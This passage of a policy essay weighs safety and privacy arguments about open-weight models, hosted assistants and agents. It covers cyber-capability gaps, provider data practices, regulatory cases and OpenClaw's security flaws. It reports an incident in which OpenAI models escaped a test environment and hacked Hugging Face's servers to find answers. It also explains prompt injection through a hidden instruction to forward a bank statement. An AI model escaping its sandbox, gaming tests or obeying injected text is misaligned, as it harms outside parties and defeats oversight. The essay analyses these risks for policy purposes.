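| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had not covered all the steps. Those six could still be right about the danger, but they hadn't shown how much of it came from open models.

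How much an open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. It may give a novice much more than he can find on the web but very little more than a hosted assistant will tell him. If the hosted assistant's guardrails are easy to bypass, the open model adds less, so a weakness in the first premise also weakens the third. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safer.

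The US government used the same approach. In 2023 President Biden ordered a report on open-weight models, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) prepared. The report, published in July 2024, recommended that the government watch for emerging risks but not restrict the weights of models then available (NTIA, 2024). It proposed that officials collect and evaluate evidence, act on their findings, and keep the option to restrict certain classes of weights later. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) says that the agency reached its conclusion through a marginal risk analysis. That conclusion was about the models of 2024, so companies that cite it in favour of today's much stronger models need fresh evidence.

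Bengio and colleagues consider marginal risk a useful idea but point out that comparing each new model only with the previous one misses the cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive models each raised the number of successful attacks by 5% over the model before, every release might look acceptable, but together they would raise the number by 63%.

The evidence on hacking has changed since 2024. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reports an experiment with the Firefox browser. Mozilla, its developer, publishes the code of a security fix some time before users receive the update. During this interval, GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, and one of these attacks needed only $1,000 worth of computing. This is evidence that attackers could use the model this way, but not that any have done so.

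There is less evidence of actual damage. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked. Anthropic had limited access to the model in April because of its hacking ability. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, yet there was little public sign of change more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Serious software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He still expected attacks to accelerate rather than suddenly become catastrophic, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

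Lambert's argument is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it covers only a month or two, and victims may not discover a break-in for some time. They also usually can't tell which model the attacker used. The third premise is well supported for fake sexual images. For cyberattacks, open models clearly give attackers more ability than they did in 2024, but nobody has shown how much extra damage has followed.

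### How much time closure buys

If open-weight models eventually match today's closed ones, keeping a model closed only delays the spread of its abilities. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the delay for hacking was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

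AISI used 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight were for experts with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. For each open model, AISI found earlier closed models with a similar average success rate and counted the months between their releases.

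AISI also ran the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also lack active defenders, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

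Other organisations have made similar estimates. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 independently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses the newer GLM-5.3 using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
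| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |

The gap may not stay at this size. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's researchers think GLM-5.3 now has strong abilities of the same kind, but Barry's figure suggests it is closer to the best closed models of early 2026, before the jump. Closed models have since improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's most difficult range. If the gap holds, people will be able to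 download models of similar ability by about the middle of 2027.

The delay gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a developer finishes a closed model in January that is much better at finding software flaws, and immediately gives trusted security teams access. An open model of similar ability would appear between May and August. Before then, the teams would have to find the flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. A hospital that never updates its equipment would not benefit from the delay.

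Anthropic tried to use such a delay with Mythos Preview. It gave early access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is the best evidence that restricting access can do some good. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until users have the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help an attacker who has a capable model. Software makers would therefore have to find more flaws and deliver updates faster.

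Defenders in biology can't work this quickly. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and billions of people waited much longer. Other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling medicines, could take years to put in place around the world. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

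A delay of a few months would thus do less good in biology, and a mistaken release could do more damage. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how long the delay in biology would be. It is also unsettled how much models help would-be attackers. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. But by 2025, several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices, and released them with extra safeguards.

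### When closed systems fail

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent, later identified as OpenAI's, had broken into its systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI had reduced its models' guardrails and set them a series of test problems to measure how good they were at hacking. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

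Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an attack. Its staff first gave records of the attack to leading hosted models, but the unnamed providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

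No customer had asked for the breach, and the models were running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so it wasn't ordinary misuse and doesn't show that a criminal could have done the same through ChatGPT. But keeping the weights private didn't protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI's control failed where it should have been greatest. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual traffic, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack by the time the two companies spoke, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Until the source was known, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open one.

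The investigation also shows that guardrails can hinder defenders. SaferAI had counted GLM-5.2's failure to refuse hacking tasks as a safety problem, but a model that refused them would have been useless to Hugging Face's investigators. Closed providers can reduce this problem by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their models with the strongest hacking abilities. But a company under attack may not have time to apply. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers beforehand, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

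### From added harm to stricter treatment

Even if open release adds some harm, that alone doesn't justify restricting it. Governments also have to consider what the public would lose. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle this, because it doesn't measure the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it. These benefits include independent safety research, private use of sensitive data and versions for languages that large companies neglect. A restriction would also have to cover the models that cause the harm. If the United States stopped only its own companies from publishing weights, attackers could still download foreign models such as GLM-5.3.

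Tse and colleagues offer a more limited version of the conclusion, in which restrictions depend on how dangerous the particular model is. A developer would publish a model's weights if the risk remained acceptable even with the safeguards removed. It would release a more dangerous model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of one that crossed a "red line", such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. Models more capable than the best closed ones would undergo the most testing and outside audits, while those well behind would undergo little. Governments could require some of these tests, which would raise the question of who can afford them.

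This version fits the evidence better than a general rule against open weights. A small model that summarises documents poses none of the dangers that justify the argument. For hacking, a staged release gives defenders some time, and they also benefit from having the model. The case for holding back weights is strongest in biology, where defences are slow and a single successful attack could kill many people. But filtering training data also works best in biology, so a developer may be able to publish a useful model trained without the most dangerous material.

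## The argument that a large provider's assistant protects privacy

Large providers also present their assistants as safe to trust with users' own confidential information. An established company employs security staff, signs contracts that limit what it does with business customers' data, and lets ordinary users delete chats or keep them out of training. Mishandling data would also damage its reputation. An unknown app may offer none of these protections, and people who set up an assistant at home have to secure it themselves.

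Supporters of open-weight models reply that someone who runs a model on her own computer doesn't need a company's promise of privacy, because what she types never leaves that computer.

Both arguments are incomplete. Security staff keep outsiders away from stored conversations, but they don't stop the provider from using those conversations itself, and being well known doesn't guarantee that a provider will show restraint. In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million over a Facebook feature that gained access to Android users' photos and videos without their consent, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy's €805 million fine over user photos*. Meta says users had to grant permission first, and plans to appeal. The argument for local models assumes that the owner's computer is secure. Neither argument covers people who have never used the assistant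 but whose details the developer collected to train the model.

### What happens to a message

Suppose a woman with a free account tells a hosted assistant that her hands have gone numb, that she fears multiple sclerosis and that she hasn't told her employer. Encryption protects her message on its way to the provider. A messaging app can keep a message encrypted until it reaches a friend's phone, but the assistant's model runs on the provider's servers and needs the readable text. What happens to the message after that depends mostly on the provider's policies.

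Two studies compare these policies. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 documents from six American developers, including privacy policies, help pages and notices inside the chatbots. They hand-coded the documents using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Both studies are evidence of what companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do.

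The provider first stores the message. King and colleagues found that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose another period. Anthropic kept Claude chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Meta promised only that it would keep information no longer than it needed to. All six developers appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

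The provider may then train a model on the message. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers did this by default. Anthropic was the last to start, in September 2025; before that it had trained only on the chats of users who agreed. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention training on chats; the researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot about using people's content to improve its services, "including AI models".

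The table gives their reading of the written policies as of May 2025, updated for Anthropic's change.

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Offers a clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

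Opting out can be harder than the table suggests. Christakis explains in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, a summary of his study, that Gemini users who turn off the relevant setting generally lose their saved chats as well. At at least two providers, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button makes the whole conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. King and colleagues found only one developer, Microsoft, that described how it removed names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Removing those details still might not hide the woman's identity if she had mentioned her job and her town.

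An employee or contractor may also read the message. All five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to do this for purposes such as safety, quality and customer support. Only Gemini displays a prominent warning not to enter anything the user wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Reviewed chats can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. Reviewers sometimes learn who the user is. King and colleagues cite contract workers for Meta who told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

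Automated filters scan users' messages for signs of danger, such as a plan to hurt someone. One provider may keep a flagged conversation for two years and the filter's numerical scores for seven. This scanning is part of the monitoring that makes hosted models harder to misuse. The two main safety arguments for hosted assistants therefore conflict, because watching more closely for criminals makes everyone else's conversations less private.

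In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers in the United States. OpenAI personalises the adverts by default, and uses past chats to choose them if the user has also left ChatGPT's memory on. During the Super Bowl, Anthropic advertised Claude as free of adverts, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said there were no plans for them in Gemini. All five providers promise in some form not to sell users' data, but they share it with contractors such as cloud companies and review firms, usually under contracts that limit its use.

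Finally, a court or the police may demand the message. The woman can delete it from her account, but this won't help if the provider still has a copy.

A hospital with a business contract gets better terms, since developers typically leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. The providers' argument is therefore much stronger for organisations that pay for privacy than for the woman with the free account. The business terms also show that the companies know how to offer stronger protection and have chosen not to make it the default for consumers.

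Christakis found no "landscape of abuse", but found that users can't easily learn who may read their chats. The American providers in his study reserved much the same rights as DeepSeek to train on chats and have people review them. An established provider may still have better security than DeepSeek, and different governments can demand its data than can demand DeepSeek's.

The companies' plans have since gone further. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies for the whole EU. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, several of these companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' agents could reach, but have now promised not to. The regulator considers such training illegal and was particularly concerned about people who write to an agent's user without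 knowing that the agent can read their messages. Phone makers raise a similar concern when they refuse rival assistants access to messages. The companies made the plan despite having security staff and reputations to protect, and they dropped it only after the regulator intervened.

### The call for an "AI privilege"

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training its models on millions of the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs as possible evidence, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes. The order included chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. It didn't affect customers with ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu accounts, or programmers with zero-data-retention contracts, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls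 for 'AI privilege' as OpenAI clarifies court order*. OpenAI said it would hold the chats in a separate system that only a few legal and security staff could open.

OpenAI objected in court and then appealed to the public. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI chats should be as private as talking to*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the dispute made it more urgent to discuss "something like 'AI privilege'", and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but the idea of AI privilege is still part of the privacy debate.

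Under American law, a client can refuse to reveal what he told his lawyer in confidence to get legal advice, and can prevent the lawyer from revealing it. This right belongs to the client, who may give it up. It doesn't protect a client who uses the lawyer's advice to commit a crime. The lawyer also has duties, such as not exploiting the client's secrets.

A similar privilege could help the woman with the numb hands. If her employer dismissed her and she sued, its lawyers might ask for her chats to show that she had concealed an illness, and the privilege would let her refuse. A guest post on the OECD's website, *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, urges policymakers to explore this kind of protection and calls for providers to publish how often they open users' conversations and how often outsiders demand them.

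But in the case that prompted Altman's proposal, the newspaper was suing OpenAI, not its users, and wanted the logs as evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles. If a provider could invoke the privilege itself, it could keep evidence about its own conduct out of court. The same problem would arise if parents sued over a chatbot's advice to their child, or if a regulator investigated whether an assistant discriminated against some users.

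Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving the privilege only to the user and letting courts order anonymised samples. Wang took a similar approach without a privilege. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, because they were relevant and several safeguards protected users' privacy. OpenAI's objection served its own interests but had some merit, because the story someone tells in a chat can still reveal who they are.

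Christakis objects that a provider can't credibly ask to keep outsiders away from users' conversations while it reuses, reviews or profits from them itself. A lawyer who did that with clients' secrets could lose the right to practise.

Public safety further complicates the debate over AI privilege. Newman (2026), in *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets*, links the debate to a school shooting in Canada and a police raid in France, which raised the question of what a company should do when a user reveals plans for violence. Doctors and therapists face the same dilemma, and many legal systems allow or require them to warn the authorities in some cases. An AI privilege would presumably need similar exceptions, and someone would have to read or scan the chats to apply them.

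### Cloud servers that the provider can't read

A provider could avoid many of these problems if it were technically unable to read its users' messages. Apple introduced a system with this aim, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Meta built one for WhatsApp called Private Processing, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

The basic method is similar, though the details differ. Before sending anything, the user's device requests proof of which software the server is running. The server replies with a statement signed by its hardware, a step called attestation. If the software matches a version the device accepts, the device encrypts the message so that only that server can open it. The server runs the model, returns the answer and erases the data. Meta uses AMD and Nvidia chips that shield the data even from the machine's operators, while Apple uses its own chips.

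If the system works as intended, the provider has no messages to train on, show to reviewers or hand over to a court later. This protects users better than a privacy policy, which a company can rewrite. Christakis calls the first "constraint-based" protection and the second "promise-based". He proposes that consumer assistants offer a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects, starting with health. In this mode, the provider would not use data for training or advertising, would delete it quickly, and would allow human access only in exceptional cases that auditors could check later.

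Users of protected processing must still trust the chip's designer and whoever has inspected the software. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, often with physical access to the machine. The protection also covers only requests sent to these servers. An assistant might send one question there and another to an ordinary server, and the user may not notice. The protection does not cover chat history on an unlocked phone or a search query that the assistant passes to another company.

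The protected server also limits monitoring. A filter can run inside it and refuse a dangerous request, but the provider's staff can't read an account's past conversations to find out what a suspected criminal has been doing.

### Running the model at home

If the woman runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, no provider can store her message, train on it or use it to choose adverts. This is the best available way to keep secrets from AI companies. Christakis asked the five hosted assistants how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other users. All five answered that the risk was very or extremely low, then suggested precautions, including moving sensitive work to a local model.

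Her privacy now depends on the laptop. A thief can read her chats if she hasn't encrypted the disk, and so can a hacker who tricks her into installing malicious software. Her backup program may copy the chats to a cloud service without her thinking about it. If she sets up a home server to use the model from her phone too, a mistake in the settings may open it to strangers. A large provider would probably avoid most of these errors. But its servers hold the conversations of millions of people, so they are a more attractive target, and a single break-in could expose many people at once. Running a model locally therefore suits a hospital with competent technical staff better than a person with an old laptop and no interest in updating it.

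Keeping data on a personal device doesn't prevent legal demands, since the police can seize a laptop and a court can order its owner to produce files. But the owner will usually know that somebody has asked for the data.

Separately, a model's weights can store parts of its training data, including personal details, which the model can later reproduce. Christakis mentions research by Stanford and Yale in which leading closed models reproduced thousands of words from their training data in response to carefully chosen prompts. Open-weight models can memorise data too, and running one locally does not protect the people whose details it contains.

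Running a model locally protects the user better, but a hosted service gives people whose information is in the training data a better chance of a remedy. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it couldn't currently remove one person's information from a trained model. It adds the information to a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from including it in answers, but only if OpenAI can verify that the information is about the person who complained. Verification often fails for people with common names. The developer of an open-weight model can't impose even an imperfect blocklist on downloaded copies, or retire them as OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

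### The Canadian findings against OpenAI

In May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta finished a joint investigation of ChatGPT. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which powered the service when the investigation began. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators accepted that OpenAI had legitimate reasons to build ChatGPT but found that it had broken privacy law in doing so.

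More than 99% of the first-stage training data came from publicly accessible web pages. These included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics and post rumours about others. The regulators judged this collection too broad. OpenAI argued that it had implied consent, but the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators disagreed. They reasoned that sensitive information generally requires express consent, and that people who posted online couldn't have expected a company to train a chatbot on their words.

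The regulators were less critical of training on users' chats. They agreed it helped OpenAI improve the model, and OpenAI had filtered out some personal details. But the same three regulators held that OpenAI should have asked for express consent, because many users didn't realise that human trainers might read their conversations. Quebec's regulator added that the privacy settings should have kept chats out of training by default. These findings weaken the providers' argument about user controls, because people can't use a control they don't know about.

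OpenAI had also released the models before finalising a policy on how long to keep personal information. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, federal commissioner Dufresne (2026) concluded that the company had launched ChatGPT "without having fully addressed known privacy issues".

OpenAI disputed most of the findings but changed its practices. It now uses a new filter to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data. It also promised to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before their first message, that it may review their chats and use them for training. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments.

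The four regulators disagreed about whether this was enough. The federal commissioner considered the complaint justified but "conditionally resolved". Quebec's regulator found that the problems with consent and retention remained unresolved. The Alberta and British Columbia regulators held that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for the scraped data used to train its models. Their reasoning seems to apply equally to an open-weight model trained on scraped web pages.

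### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy had acted much earlier. On 20 March 2023, a bug allowed some ChatGPT users to see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI suspended the service there, and Italy became the first Western country to block ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). In April, the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and introduced age checks.

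The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had failed to inform people properly, verify users' ages or report the March 2023 breach. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI no longer has to do either. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, annulled the decision in March 2026 because the Garante lacked the authority to make it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company operating across Europe answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that office in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings.

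The Garante argued that it was still responsible for violations that had ended before then. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates national privacy regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. The Garante should therefore have sent its file to Dublin, as other regulators did. The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so it didn't rule on whether the company had broken the law. The Garante could appeal, but there seem to be no reports that it has.

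PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out that a company without a European subsidiary may have to deal with regulators in all 30 countries that apply the GDPR. In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, according to the Italian news agency Radiocor. Among other faults, the company had been late to appoint the EU representative required of companies with no office there. The rule that helped OpenAI is therefore more useful to a company that can afford a Dublin office.

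The ban changed ChatGPT more than the fine did. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), also by Christakis, describes other cases in which regulators got companies to change their practices without fining them. Pressure from the Irish regulator led Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year and X to stop using such posts to train its Grok chatbot.

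### Italy and DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. According to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained in late January 2025 about the Chinese company's handling of personal data. On 28 January the Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what data it collected, why, and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied the next day that it didn't operate in Italy, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

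The Garante found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several violations. The privacy policy was available only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek had no representative in the EU. It also stored users' data in China, which the Garante considered a breach of the GDPR's security requirements.

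The order is addressed to the two companies that run DeepSeek and covers processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service". It doesn't mention the weights of the R1 model, which DeepSeek had published ten days earlier. An Italian hospital could therefore continue to run a downloaded copy, and would itself be responsible for following the GDPR. The order thus targeted the flow of data that worried the Garante without restricting other uses of the model. The Garante didn't address whether the weights themselves contain Italians' personal data.

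Christakis reported that the ban was still in force in March 2026. By then DeepSeek had become more willing to deal with Italian officials. In January it reached an agreement with the competition authority, which had accused it of not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings and an Italian version of the chatbot, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

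### Whether companies shaped these decisions

The DeepSeek order is the most plausible candidate for regulatory capture among these cases, because it removed a competitor of the large American providers from the Italian market. But the known complaint came from a consumer group, and there is no public evidence that a rival asked for the order. The Garante had also blocked ChatGPT for similar reasons in 2023, so it would probably have acted without encouragement from industry. ChatGPT returned within weeks because OpenAI made changes, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. DeepSeek's nationality may also have had some influence. D'Ottavio quotes a member of the Garante's board who contrasted democratic data protection in Europe with state control in China. Still, unlike some governments' security bans on Chinese models, this order was based on data protection law and left Italians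 free to use the model through another host, so it did the public fairly little harm.

In the ChatGPT cases, regulators acted against the wishes of the market leader. The court in Rome did give OpenAI what it wanted, but it applied a general rule that predates ChatGPT. The public may still have lost something, because no European regulator or court has yet settled whether OpenAI trained its early models lawfully. In Canada, OpenAI failed to persuade the regulators that it had valid consent, though the federal commissioner accepted its promises as a sufficient remedy.

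The AI privilege is the only clear request from a company. Wang rejected OpenAI's privacy arguments when she ordered it to hand over the logs. If a legislature considers a bill to create the privilege, its most revealing detail will be whether only the user can invoke the privilege or the provider can too.

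## Security arguments against open-source agents and open phones

An agent can read its user's email, open their apps and send messages in their name, so a mistake or an attack can do much more harm than with a chatbot. In 2026 this risk led to two disputes about whose agents people can trust. Regulators warned the public about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install themselves. Google and Apple told the European Union that it would be dangerous to open their phones to other companies' assistants. OpenClaw is open because its code is public, while an open phone would allow rival assistants, including closed ones such as ChatGPT.

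### Why assistants need so much access

A phone's operating system normally keeps apps apart, so that a game can't read the user's messages or open her bank account. An assistant is useful largely because it crosses these barriers. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) divides what an assistant needs into four groups. The user must be able to call it up, for example with a spoken phrase. It needs context, such as her screen and calendar. It has to act in other apps, and it needs enough of the phone's computing resources to do so quickly.

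In an example from the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a user asks an assistant for her usual restaurant order, and it opens the delivery app, selects the dish and adds the address. It can do this through "screen automation", operating the app as a person would, in a separate virtual window, while she does something else. An assistant that can order dinner this way could also transfer money in a banking app unless something stops it.

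This access is dangerous even if the maker is honest. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), warns that an agent may misinterpret a command and delete all of a user's email. An attacker who takes over the agent gets all of its access. A closed assistant from a famous company needs the same access to do the same job, so it is also dangerous, though the company's engineers may manage the risk better.

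### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack that worries security researchers most. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the two. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's email, and a message from a stranger contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it. The model may ignore the instruction, but the attacker can send many versions to many people and needs only a few to work.

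The harm from tricking an AI assistant depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write summaries, the worst result is probably a false summary. If it can also search a user's files and send email, it may send an attacker something private, such as a bank statement. Developers can train the model to recognise attempts to trick it, limit what it can reach, or make it ask before it does anything risky. Each defence has a drawback. For example, a person who has to approve every step may soon start approving them without reading.

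Hidden instructions work on both open and closed products. An attacker who has a copy of the agent and the model can test the attack in private, whereas the provider of a hosted assistant might notice the attempts. But an attacker can also test the attack on a hosted assistant through an ordinary account, and the attempts may look like normal use.

### OpenClaw and the regulators' warnings

Peter Steinberger, a programmer in Vienna, released OpenClaw in November 2025 after building it as a weekend project. A user installs it on her own computer or a rented server and connects it to a model, often a closed one such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. She gives it instructions through a messaging app, as she would a colleague, according to The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026). By April 2026 the OpenClaw project claimed more than three million users, according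 to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026).

Security problems with OpenClaw soon appeared. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes a scan in late January that found nearly a thousand installations that anyone on the internet could access without a password. Another researcher got into such systems, found login credentials and months of private chats, and could run commands with full administrator rights. In February, researchers counted more than 42,000 internet addresses with exposed OpenClaw control panels, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026) gives a lower count of about 21,000 from the security company Censys. It adds that about 12% of the "skills" (add-ons that teach the agent new tasks) on OpenClaw's public marketplace contained malicious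 software.

China's industry ministry was one of the first authorities to respond. On 5 February it warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw was at higher risk "under default or improper configurations" (CGTN, 2026). A week later the Dutch data protection authority warned people against using OpenClaw and similar experimental systems. The authority said that such "open-source tools" may not meet basic security requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It advised against installing them on computers that hold sensitive data, such as passwords, financial records or employee files, and stressed that running an agent locally doesn't guarantee security.

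In March, China's cyber emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that instructions hidden in a web page could trick the agent into revealing a user's system keys. *Agency warns of security risks in AI tool OpenClaw due to vulnerabilities* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the team also pointed to the agent's extensive system privileges. Six days later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD) issued an alert, and the Hong Kong government told its departments not to install OpenClaw. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned their staff not to install it on work devices.

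These warnings were soft law, official advice that didn't ban the software but could still keep it off many office computers.

### What caused the faults

Only the Dutch warning seems to have linked the danger to open source. The Chinese warnings were mostly about settings and privileges, and the PCPD's was about access rights, design flaws and unchecked add-ons. The evidence fits these explanations better than it fits the Dutch one.

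Weak default settings helped strangers get into OpenClaw. Kaspersky explains that the program trusted connections that appeared to come from the same computer, and that a badly configured server could expose its controls to the whole internet. A closed program with the same default would have had the same fault. Broad permissions made each break-in much more serious because the intruder could reach everything the agent could.

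Openness affected security in less direct ways. OpenClaw's marketplace let strangers offer add-ons before anyone had checked them properly, but a company could run a closed agent's marketplace just as carelessly. People who install software themselves may also make mistakes that a provider's staff would avoid, and nobody can make them install a fix.

Public code can also help defenders. In a post on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger told critics that the software "got safer quickly" because it was open. People had filed 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It accepted only 14 of the 109 reports that senders had labelled critical. The project was judging its own faults, though anyone who doubts its judgements can inspect the code.

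ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, two of high severity and none critical, and that the project fixed all those that needed action. OpenAI, which supports OpenClaw, organised the programme that included the audit. Some defaults were still weak in August. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that version 2.0 included a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code, but left it switched off by default. The new version also stored users' passwords and keys without encryption.

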